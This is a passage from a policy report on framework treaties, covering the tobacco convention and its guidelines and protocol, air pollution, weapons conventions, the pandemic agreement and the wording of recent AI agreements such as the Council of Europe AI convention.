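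The advertising ban shows how little a deadline can achieve. In 2023, 145 parties reported a comprehensive ban, but only about half of all parties banned displays in shops, and only a quarter banned advertising on the global internet. The treaty defines advertising very broadly, so the rule is more general than vague. The weakness is that governments assess themselves, and WHO notes that they tend to call their rules comprehensive while reporting gaps in the same questionnaire. Some also use the treaty's constitutional exception. In 2025, 26 parties reported that their constitutions prevented a full ban, although 21 of these said they restricted all forms of marketing.

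Tobacco taxes show a similar gap. Most parties report a tax policy, but only 40 countries meet WHO's benchmark of taxes that make up at least 75 per cent of the retail price, according to NCD Alliance's *Eleventh session of the Conference of the Parties (COP11)* (2025). By comparison, 110 countries have adopted graphic warnings or plain packaging, according to Global Issues' *Global Tobacco Control Efforts Protect up to 6.1 Billion People* (2025).

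Vague questions also make governments look more compliant. In 2023, 161 parties reported that the warnings on tobacco packs were "large, clear, visible and legible", but only 146 reported that the warnings covered at least 30 per cent of the pack's main faces, the treaty's minimum. At least 15 parties therefore claimed large warnings without reporting that they met the minimum size.

### How guidelines filled the gaps

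The treaty instructed its conference of the parties to propose guidelines for several articles. The conference adopted the first in 2007, and by 2014 its guidelines covered most of the measures to reduce demand. The guidelines are not binding in themselves, but they need no ratification and apply to every party from the day the conference adopts them.

The guidelines supply much of the detail that the treaty lacks. Article 8 has no deadline for smoke-free places, but its guidelines set one of five years and extend the protection to all indoor workplaces and public places, as the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2023) explains. The secretariat now lists Article 8 among the treaty's "time-bound" articles, although the deadline appears only in the guidelines.

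The packaging rules offer a rough test of whether guidelines can make up for soft wording. The treaty requires health warnings to rotate and allows but does not require them to include pictures, while the guidelines recommend both. Article 16, on sales to minors, also mixes firm and soft wording, but the conference never adopted guidelines for it.

| Measure | Wording in the treaty | Guidelines? | Parties reporting it in 2023 |
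|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating warnings | "Shall" | Yes | 77% |
| Pictures in warnings | "May" | Yes | 73% |
| No sales to minors | "Shall" | No | 91% |
| No sales of single cigarettes or small packs | "Shall endeavour" | No | 69% |
| No sales from open shelves | "May" | No | 63% |

The optional measure did almost as well as the mandatory one when both had guidelines, while softer measures without guidelines lagged by more than 20 percentage points. Picture warnings were also almost nonexistent at the start, since Canada became the first country to require them only in 2000. Under the Paris Principles, by contrast, optional features did no better than features the drafters had left out.

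Five measures is a small sample, though, and cost could also explain this. Manufacturers pay to print the pictures, whereas enforcing a ban on single cigarettes means policing street sellers who depend on selling them.

Guidelines have had less effect where they target the industry directly. Article 5.3 imposes a binding but vague duty to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests, and the conference adopted detailed guidelines for it in 2008. In 2025, only 44 per cent of reporting parties had measures to limit unnecessary contact between officials and tobacco companies. Of the 129 parties that reported, 66 named interference by the industry and its allies as an obstacle, and 33 called it their main one.

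### The protocol on illicit trade

The treaty's only protocol deals with smuggling and other illegal trade in tobacco. The parties decided to negotiate it in 2007 and adopted it in Seoul in November 2012. It entered into force in September 2018, after 40 ratifications. It requires members to license manufacturers and importers and to put a unique mark on every cigarette pack so that officials can trace where it left the legal supply chain. Each member has five years to set up this system for cigarettes and ten for other tobacco products, and may not hand the job to the tobacco industry.

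By November 2025 the protocol had 71 parties, about 39 per cent of the convention's membership, according to PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability*. Jordan joined in 2024 and North Macedonia in 2025. Of the 69 parties due to report that year, 46 did, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat.

The protocol's effect is hard to separate from that of other laws. In 2023, 83 parties to the convention said they had developed a tracking system, more than had joined the protocol. European Union law had already required such a system in every member state, whether or not that state had joined the protocol.

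Smuggling was a natural subject for a protocol because no government can stop it alone. A pack of cigarettes that evades tax in one country may come from a factory in another. Finance ministries also had a reason to support the talks, since smuggling costs them revenue. A protocol on restaurant smoking bans or larger health warnings would add less, because a government can adopt those measures whatever its neighbours do.

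The other candidate for a protocol was cross-border advertising. Article 13 obliges the parties to consider one, and in 2006 they commissioned preparatory work on both subjects. They then chose to cover advertising in guidelines. This was easier than making a protocol, since the one on smuggling took five years to negotiate and almost six more to enter into force. But the low figure for full advertising bans suggests that the guidelines were not enough. Having them may also have made a second protocol seem less urgent.

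The parties kept to the same approach at their conference in Geneva in November 2025, and none of the measures described here added a binding duty. According to Génération Sans Tabac's *COP11 outcome*, they adopted a report with 30 recommendations on liability, one of the treaty's softest duties. Only nine parties had reported any progress on liability that year. The conference also supported "forward-looking" policies, such as cutting nicotine in cigarettes to minimally addictive or non-addictive levels, and recognised the need for domestic funding, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Governments' environmental options now include a ban on cigarette filters. NCD Alliance complained that negotiators had significantly weakened several of the draft decisions.

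### Plain packaging in court

The guidelines on packaging and advertising also suggest that parties "should consider" plain packaging, which strips packs of logos and brand colours and leaves the brand name in a standard typeface. The treaty doesn't mention plain packaging. The suggestion is too mild for any government to breach, but it helped governments that followed it when they had to defend themselves.

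Australia required plain tobacco packaging from December 2012. Philip Morris's Hong Kong subsidiary sued under an investment treaty. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 without judging the packaging rules, because it found that the company had restructured itself to be able to sue.

Philip Morris also brought a case against Uruguay, over rules that required warnings to cover 80 per cent of the pack and limited each brand to one variant. The tribunal ruled for Uruguay in July 2016, relying partly on the tobacco convention and its guidelines. It held that a country with limited resources did not have to produce its own studies when it could draw on the evidence behind the treaty. One of the three arbitrators dissented over the single-variant rule, which the convention did not call for and no other country had adopted. The convention therefore helped governments most when they stayed close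 to its guidelines.

Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia challenged the Australian law at the World Trade Organization. The panel ruled for Australia in June 2018. It did not accept the guidelines as an international standard, a status that would have created a presumption in the law's favour, but it used them as further support for its finding that plain packaging could help reduce smoking. The Appellate Body upheld the result in June 2020.

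These cases gave the guidelines some legal weight, which helped governments that wanted to go beyond the treaty's minimum but put no pressure on those that preferred to do nothing. More countries have since adopted plain packaging, including Georgia, Oman and Côte d'Ivoire. The International Court's climate opinion went further than these cases by reading vague treaty duties as limits on what governments may choose.

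### Did the treaty reduce smoking?

The share of people aged 15 or older who use tobacco fell from 29 per cent in 2005 to 20 per cent in 2022, according to WHO. Hagen and colleagues credit the treaty with 118 million fewer users. But cigarette consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so the decline alone is weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about the treaty's effect. Shannon Gravely and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of Key Demand-Reduction Measures of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, compared 126 countries. They counted how many of five measures (taxes, smoking bans, warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting) each country had raised to the highest level between 2007 and 2014, and compared this with the change in its smoking rate from 2005 to 2015. Each extra measure was associated with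 a fall of 1.57 percentage points in the smoking rate, or 0.94 points after adjusting for region, income and membership of the treaty.

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, found no sign that the treaty had sped up the global decline. They collected cigarette consumption figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which together accounted for over 95 per cent of the world total, and tested them in two ways:

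- **A break in the trend.** They calculated how much consumption per adult changed each year and looked for a shift after governments adopted the treaty in 2003. The yearly change became less favourable by about 24 cigarettes per adult, but this was not significant at the 5 per cent level.
- **A forecast.** They used the pre-2003 relationship between smoking and factors such as income and politics to predict what would have happened without the treaty. By 2008 actual consumption was 150 cigarettes per adult above the forecast, well within the margin of error.

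The results were similar when they counted from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year the treaty became binding on each country.

Both studies could be right, because they address different questions. Gravely and colleagues asked whether countries that adopted strong policies saw smoking fall faster. Hoffman and colleagues asked whether the treaty changed the world trend. Even if the policies work, the treaty would have had little effect on that trend if governments would have adopted them anyway, or adopted them but didn't enforce them.

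The treaty's effect may also have been too small for the second study to detect. If the treaty led countries to adopt an average of half a measure more than they otherwise would have, the first study's adjusted estimate implies that smoking would fall by about half a percentage point from an average of roughly 25 per cent, which means 2 per cent fewer smokers. In the forecast test, consumption in 2008 had to differ from the prediction by 364 cigarettes per adult to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If consumption also fell by 2 per cent, the drop would be that large only if the average adult smoked about 50 cigarettes a day.

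The global average also hides a large difference between richer and poorer countries. By 2013, people in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes per adult each year than forecast, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and that companies may have moved their marketing to places with weaker rules. If so, comparing countries would overstate the worldwide benefit of strict policies, much as leaving out imports made Kyoto's domestic emission cuts look better.

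Enforcement capacity may also matter. A study cited in *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century* found that stronger policies reduced daily smoking in countries that had been well prepared early on, while those that began with weak controls and many smokers struggled to reduce it even as they added policies.

A later study found a benefit among the people most likely to respond to the treaty. *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) examined smoking among people under 25 and quitting among those aged 45 to 59 in 170 countries, excluding China. It compared the ten years after ratification with earlier trends in countries at the same income level, and estimated that ratification was associated with 24 million fewer young smokers and 2 million more people who had quit. Young people smoke a small share of the world's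 cigarettes, so a change among them could easily fail to show up in total consumption. But almost every country ratified within a few years of the others, so the study can't fully separate the treaty's effect from anything else that was turning young people away from cigarettes that decade.

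## Framework treaties beyond ozone, climate and tobacco

The best-known framework treaties cover ozone, climate and tobacco, and each led to a protocol. Historians have less reason to write about a framework that led to nothing, so these three probably make the framework approach look more reliable than it is. Comparing many treaties at once can correct for this, as can adding cases where the detailed rules came late or never.

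### Do shallow treaties become deep?

George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom compared environmental treaties in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000). They called the theory behind many framework treaties "transformational". Negotiators let in every state, ask little at first, decide by consensus, and rely on meetings and shared science to change what governments want. If the theory is right, such treaties should end up deeper than others, but they found little support for it in the record.

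An earlier formal model in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) suggests why. In the model, the states keenest on cooperation start alone and admit others gradually. The group ends up with deeper rules than if everyone had joined at the start, because the keen states set the standard before the reluctant ones have a say.

The 2000 comparison has its own selection problem, which probably makes frameworks look worse than they are. Governments tend to use frameworks for harder problems, where they couldn't agree on anything firmer. A framework on a hard problem could end up shallower than an ordinary treaty on an easy one and still have helped. It was also early to judge in 2000, because the Kyoto Protocol was not yet in force and governments had only just begun to negotiate the tobacco convention.

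In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan questioned the premise that wide membership means shallow rules. In Gilligan's model, the trade-off appears only if every member has to adopt the same policy. If a treaty can set different duties for different states, a reluctant member can accept weaker duties without weakening anyone else's. The ozone treaty, for example, sets separate timetables for developing countries.

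Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, are more favourable to starting small. They argue that governments need time to agree that a problem exists, to try out policies, and to trust an institution before they give it power. Some of their best examples of tightening involve no protocol at all:

- **A court.** The European Court of Human Rights had issued only nine judgments by 1970. By 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year and had given precise content to the general wording of the European Convention on Human Rights.
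- **Decisions of the parties.** The Ramsar Convention requires states to promote the "wise use" of wetlands, and its members later spelled out what that means.
- **A committee.** The members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, set up a standing committee in 1979. It came to recommend trade suspensions against persistent violators, although the treaty's text doesn't specifically provide for them.

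Bodansky and Diringer picked these examples because the rules grew stronger, so the sample can't show how often that happens. They say that such strengthening isn't inevitable, and they cite reversals such as the 1966 Luxembourg Compromise, which limited majority voting in what became the European Union.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many framework conventions later acquired protocols. A count would be feasible for environmental treaties, because Ronald Mitchell's International Environmental Agreements Database groups treaties with their protocols and amendments. But international law has no definition of a framework treaty, so someone would first have to decide which treaties qualify. The 1976 Barcelona Convention on Mediterranean pollution would be easy to miscount. It has the legal form of a framework, but governments settled some of the detail at the outset. They adopted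 it together with two protocols, and no state could join the convention without joining at least one of them.

### How long the second step takes

The table gives intervals in calendar months, ignoring days. For ozone, March 1985 to September 1987 is 30 months.

| Treaty | Framework adopted | First protocol adopted | Months | Protocol in force | Months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Mar 1985 | Sep 1987 | 2 × 12 + 6 = 30 | Jan 1989 | 1 × 12 + 4 = 16 | 46 |
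| European air pollution | Nov 1979 | Jul 1985 | 5 × 12 + 8 = 68 | Sep 1987 | 2 × 12 + 2 = 26 | 94 |
| Biodiversity | May 1992 | Jan 2000 | 7 × 12 + 8 = 92 | Sep 2003 | 3 × 12 + 8 = 44 | 136 |
| Climate | May 1992 | Dec 1997 | 5 × 12 + 7 = 67 | Feb 2005 | 7 × 12 + 2 = 86 | 153 |
| Tobacco | May 2003 | Nov 2012 | 9 × 12 + 6 = 114 | Sep 2018 | 5 × 12 + 10 = 70 | 184 |
| Conventional weapons | Oct 1980 | Oct 1995 | 15 × 12 + 0 = 180 | Jul 1998 | 2 × 12 + 9 = 33 | 213 |
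| Biological weapons | Apr 1972 | None by Dec 2026 | 54 × 12 + 8 = 656 so far | – | – | – |

Two of these rows depend on what counts as the first protocol. The air pollution row uses the first protocol that limited emissions, because an earlier one, adopted after 58 months, only shared out the cost of monitoring. The conventional weapons row uses the first protocol added after the convention was adopted. Governments adopted three others with the convention, and counting those would make the first interval zero.

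The ozone treaty, the usual model, took less than half as long as the next fastest case. The six treaties that brought a protocol into force took a median of 144.5 months, or about twelve years. At that pace, a framework adopted in January 2027 would have its first protocol in force in early 2039. Even that forecast is too optimistic, because the median leaves out treaties that never brought a protocol into force.

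### European air pollution

The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution is probably the best example in favor of the framework method. Its members, which include the United States, Canada and European countries, promised only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it "as far as possible". Bodansky and Diringer explain that governments didn't yet agree on how serious acid rain was. The convention therefore provided for monitoring and research, which gave governments better estimates of how much pollution crossed each border.

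West Germany had resisted limits on sulphur but changed sides in 1982 after reports of severe damage to its own forests. Ministers also met outside the treaty, at conferences in Ottawa and Munich that *Dynamic International Regimes* (Gehring, 1994) treats as a way of putting pressure on the official talks. At Ottawa in 1984, ten countries pledged to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. A year later, the first sulphur protocol made that pledge a legal duty for its members.

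| Agreement | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Sulphur, 1985 | The same 30% cut for every member by 1993 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 1988 | In general, no more than the 1987 level after 1994 |
| Volatile organic compounds, 1991 | Usually a 30% cut by 1999, with some choice of method and base year |
| Sulphur, 1994 | A different limit for each country, guided by how much acid soils and lakes can absorb |
| Gothenburg Protocol, 1999 | National ceilings for four pollutants by 2010 |
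| Gothenburg amendment, 2012 | New cuts for 2020, with fine particles added |

The later agreements cover more pollutants, and their limits match the damage more closely. The 1985 rule was the easiest to state, but its flat 30 per cent cut had no scientific basis, and the burden varied greatly between countries. By 1994 negotiators had enough data to set separate limits for each country, an approach Gilligan's model supports.

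The protocols' wording became firmer over time, but the evidence is mixed on whether the early ones made members cut emissions more than they would have anyway. Britain, Poland and the United States, all large emitters, stayed out of the 1985 sulphur protocol, and some of its members were already close to the target. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) found that its members cut sulphur more than non-members did, but they detected no effect of the protocol itself once they accounted for which countries chose to join. Espen Bratberg, Sigve Tjøtta and Torgeir Øines (2005) estimated that the nitrogen oxides protocol made its members' emissions fall about two percentage points a year faster than they would have without it.

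### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons outright, so it isn't strictly a framework convention, but it belongs in the comparison because governments settled the general rule first and left verification for later. The ban covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The convention provides for no inspectors, and an inspector couldn't apply that test by looking at a fermenter, which could be growing a vaccine or a weapon.

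The Soviet Union helped bring the convention into force and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it. In 1994 the members asked a negotiating group to draft a binding protocol to strengthen the convention. By 2001 the group had a text of about 200 pages that provided for declarations from relevant facilities, visits to them, and investigations of suspected breaches.

In July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft protocol and its general approach, arguing that the inspections wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and drug companies' commercial secrets. The group worked by consensus, so the talks ended. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. Both arguments have some force, but nobody could test them without the protocol.

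The members agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year on laboratories and disease outbreaks, but the exchange isn't legally binding and many members have not taken part. In 2022 they set up another working group, whose subjects include compliance and verification. The convention still has no verification protocol, more than 54 years after states first signed it.

### Conventional weapons and the November 2026 conference

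The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has a short main text, and its rules on particular weapons are in protocols. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, so it cannot join the framework without taking on specific rules. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

Consensus has sometimes produced a ban. In 1995 the members banned lasers designed to blind people, a weapon that armies had hardly begun to use and that the United States had renounced a few weeks before. Landmines, which armies already had in large numbers, were harder to ban, and in May 1996 the members agreed only to restrict them. That October, Canada invited the states that wanted a full ban to negotiate one elsewhere, and they signed it 14 months later. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in the same way in 2008. The United States, Russia and China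 have joined neither ban, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty.

The same dispute has arisen over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Before the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 70 states had said they were willing to start negotiating binding rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such talks or were open to them, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. That was roughly three quarters of the convention's 128 members. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Geo News' *States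 agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened over the final days:

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
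| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and the meeting was closed, so the account of who objected to which word is partly second-hand, but the outcome is not disputed. A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement",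 while Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, Løvold's organisation, said it amounted to two more years of delay.

An open mandate can still produce a treaty, as those from Berlin and Durban did with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. But the Durban mandate required an outcome with some legal force, and most large emitters came to want a treaty. The Geneva text allows an outcome with no legal force, and any member can insist on one.

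Russia also argued in Geneva that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. This is a reasonable reading of general wording, and Canfil's lawyers would probably accept much of it. The argument is also useful to a government that doesn't want new rules, because wording broad enough to cover a new technology lets opponents argue that nothing more specific is needed.

### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

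In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement but put off deciding what countries should get in return for sharing dangerous pathogens, which was its hardest question. Poorer countries fear that they will hand over samples and genetic data and then be among the last to get vaccines. The agreement sets up a system to link the sharing of samples and data to the sharing of vaccines, but leaves the system's terms to an annex.

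Under the resolution published by WHO (2025), no state can sign the Pandemic Agreement until the World Health Assembly has adopted its annex. With ozone and climate, governments let the general treaty go ahead alone. Once the annex is adopted, the Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

The annex was due in May 2026. Shortly before the deadline, the negotiators agreed they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and the Assembly gave them until May 2027, or until a special session if they finish sooner. After two weeks of talks in November 2026, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments repeated that they meant to finish by May 2027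 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The agreement already specifies that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests, with at least 10 per cent as a donation. These figures are of little use until governments settle the terms they depend on. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September governments were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The draft had a general definition, and governments were considering whether to add a non-exhaustive list. Nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of that round of talks raised the question of contracts, and developing countries want binding ones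 with drug companies, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*.

Delaying signature of the whole treaty gives poorer countries some leverage. If states could already sign, the duties to watch for outbreaks might take effect while vaccine sharing did not. But none of the agreement binds anyone in the meantime, and if a pandemic starts first, the resolution only urges governments to follow the agreement voluntarily. Still, an annex in May 2027 would arrive 24 months after the main text, faster than any of the later protocols in the table of intervals.

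### Which conditions went with firmer rules

Deadlines are the easiest condition to write into a treaty, but in these cases they don't distinguish the talks that succeeded from those that failed. Climate negotiators met the 1997 deadline set in Berlin. Biodiversity negotiators were supposed to finish a protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms in 1998, but talks collapsed in early 1999 over objections from grain exporters and succeeded only in January 2000. The pandemic negotiators missed their first deadline. The biological weapons group was meant to finish before a review conference in late 2001 and never did. Deadlines are still useful because they make governments meet and explain themselves, even though they can't force agreement.

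| Case | Could a majority decide? | Were affordable alternatives available? | Could outsiders check conduct? | Did the main producers agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, on adjustments | Soon after 1987 | Mostly | Yes | Tightened quickly |
| Air pollution | No, but willing states went ahead | For many countries | Mostly | Not at first | Tightened over decades |
| Climate | No | Few in 1997, many later | Mostly | No | Tightened, then loosened |
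| Tobacco smuggling | Rarely used | Little needed | In part | In part | One protocol, with limited membership |
| Biological weapons | No | Not the main issue | Poorly | No | Collapsed |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Disputed | Poorly | No | Undecided |

The table summarises judgements, and anyone who fills it in already knows how most of the cases turned out. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, but there are only six cases. The conditions also affect one another, as CFC limits and the search for substitutes did.

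Voting could have stopped one or two governments from blocking a text that most others wanted under the two weapons treaties, but it can't make a state ratify a protocol. If the CCW's members could have voted in Geneva, the majority might have had its mandate, but the United States and Russia could have ignored any resulting agreement. The ozone voting rule was more powerful because it applied to states that had already joined, and leaving would have exposed them to trade restrictions.

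Agreement among the main producers helps, but it isn't always necessary at the start. The 1985 sulphur protocol went ahead without Britain, which accepted a limit of its own in 1994. The countries that went first still got cleaner air from their own cuts, regardless of what their neighbours did. Similarly, the landmine ban spared civilians in the countries that joined, even though the largest military powers stayed out. Governments are less willing to go first if they think restraint would leave them weaker than a rival. A similar fear arose over the inspections proposed for biological weapons and in the talks on autonomous weapons. In those cases, support from three quarters of the members counts for less than it would on sulphur, because the remaining quarter includes the states whose conduct the others most want to change.

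## The wording of AI agreements signed or called for so far

Governments have signed two treaties devoted to AI, but as of autumn 2026 neither had the ratifications it needed to enter into force. The other texts so far are declarations, speeches and company pledges. The table grades each text on the three scales that Abbott and colleagues proposed.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
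| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Binding once in force | Low on conduct, high on reporting | A conference of the parties can recommend but not rule |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | Binding once in force | Low on safety, high on voting and withdrawal | A council can decide by a two-thirds vote |
| Declaration led by Finland and Norway (September 2026) | Not binding, but asks for binding oversight | Low | Asks for oversight by governments |
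| Singapore's suggestion of a UN convention (September 2026) | Not binding | Low | Suggests a possible new institution |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Not binding | Low | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |
| UN Secretary-General's call for a framework (November 2026) | Not binding | Low, apart from a deadline | Asks for international oversight |
| Seoul commitments by AI companies (2024) | Not binding | Low, apart from a deadline | Companies set and apply their own limits |

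The texts that deal most directly with the most capable AI models are not binding. The two treaties focus on human rights and on economic and technical cooperation.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its ministers adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024, after talks that included the United States, Canada and Japan. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The wording in the table comes from the text published by the Council of Europe (2024).

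| Subject | Operative words | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before first use (Article 16) | Measures shall "require, where appropriate, testing" | Whether any law requires tests, but not whether a government was right to exempt a system |
| Transparency (8) | "Adequate transparency and oversight requirements" | Whether requirements exist |
| Reliability (12) | "As appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of AI | Hardly anything |
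| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (15) | "Shall seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context" | Whether the government tried |
| Bans (16) | "Shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses | Whether an assessment took place |
| Reporting (24) | A report "within the first two years" | The filing date |

The word "appropriate" appears 13 times in the first twenty articles. As in the Paris climate agreement, the firmest duties are about procedure.

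Most of the convention's duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a government can comply by keeping laws it already has, and non-binding measures such as guidance may be enough. A state could therefore comply fully without changing anything, so the convention's depth may be zero for some members.

The explanatory report describes the principles as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality" so that they can apply in rapidly changing contexts. Negotiators also feared that prescriptive rules would put off potential members, according to *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a brief from the Berlin think tank GPPi.

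Canfil's satellite experiment supports the first reason, but only for part of the text. The convention covers an AI system's whole "lifecycle", from design to retirement, and its definition of AI doesn't depend on any one technique. This general wording should extend to new systems fairly easily. The caveat "where appropriate" doesn't help a rule keep up with technology, since a duty to test every AI system before first use would have lasted just as long. The drafters needed some way to leave out harmless systems, but instead of defining a category of risky ones, they left each government to decide when testing is appropriate.

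Private companies develop most advanced AI, and the convention gives governments a choice about how to cover them. A government must apply the convention to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", which, according to the explanatory report, can include voluntary ones. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

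Three parties had made such declarations by late October 2026, according to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Norway will apply the principles to companies. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, a detailed law it had already passed. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any, so an inspector could confirm that its declaration exists but could not check Ukraine's conduct against it.

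The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The legal scholar Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treatment of public and private users partly to the fact that states negotiated the treaty in the Council of Europe. The drafters wrote that they expect governments that choose the looser option to change their approach as they learn to regulate companies. Downs, Danish and Barsoom found little evidence to support the same hope in environmental treaties.

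The exemptions matter even more for AI safety. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all. A government also doesn't have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whoever carries them out, including private contractors. If an AI system has both security and civilian uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones. Governments using the security exemption are still expected to respect international law, but the convention doesn't assign any outside body to check.

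A further exemption covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a company trains a powerful model and lets only its own engineers use it, one lawyer could argue that the model is still in development, and another that the company has made it available to hundreds of people. The phrase is vague in the strict sense, and its vagueness affects the period when a developer would first discover a dangerous ability.

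Tightening the convention would be hard. An amendment needs approval from the Committee of Ministers, which represents only Council of Europe members, and takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The convention has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. Its preamble mentions "further instruments". These could avoid the need for unanimity if they bound only the states that ratified them, but no article sets out how to adopt one.

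Parties to the convention must settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. Their conference can make recommendations on how to interpret the text. Other members might criticize a government that read "where appropriate" as "almost never", but no body under the convention could rule against it. Each party must set up its own independent oversight body with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". A strong national regulator could do much of what a court does under other treaties, but a government that wants to evade the rules is unlikely to create one.

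GPPi urges the parties to create credible ways to verify compliance once the conference exists. It also points to HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, which the Council of Europe developed alongside the convention. HUDERIA could fill gaps in the convention's text much as the tobacco guidelines did, but those guidelines were backed by a conference that met regularly and asked governments for progress reports.

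The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to the convention in June 2026. The European Union ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), and Overheid.nl listed no other ratification in late October. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The European Union isn't a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states. If the last arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

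This pace isn't unusually slow. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer took 42 months from adoption to entry into force, and the AI convention won't reach 42 months until November 2027. But the first party to ratify already had the AI Act, so its ratification is little evidence of how governments with weaker laws will behave.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). China had proposed the body a year earlier, but no country had formally announced membership until the signing (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). By November, the organization had 38 founding members.

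The agreement mainly sets up an institution. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through it article by article. Its purposes include closing the gap between countries in access to AI, and working together on AI risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. Its functions include matching suppliers of AI with buyers, training people, and aligning governance rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI, so, like the other treaty, it does not apply to military systems.

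An inspector could check whether the organisation's council held its yearly session, members paid their contributions and a departing member gave a year's notice. The safety purposes can't be checked in the same way, because they describe what the organisation will work on, not what governments must require of developers. Companies may also help fund the organisation if the council approves and the money doesn't distort its aims. That safeguard is vague, which could matter if a large AI developer became a donor.

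The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting. Two thirds of all members must attend. These voting rules are more precise than anything in the Council of Europe's convention.

| Members | Needed to attend | Votes needed if exactly that many attend and all vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

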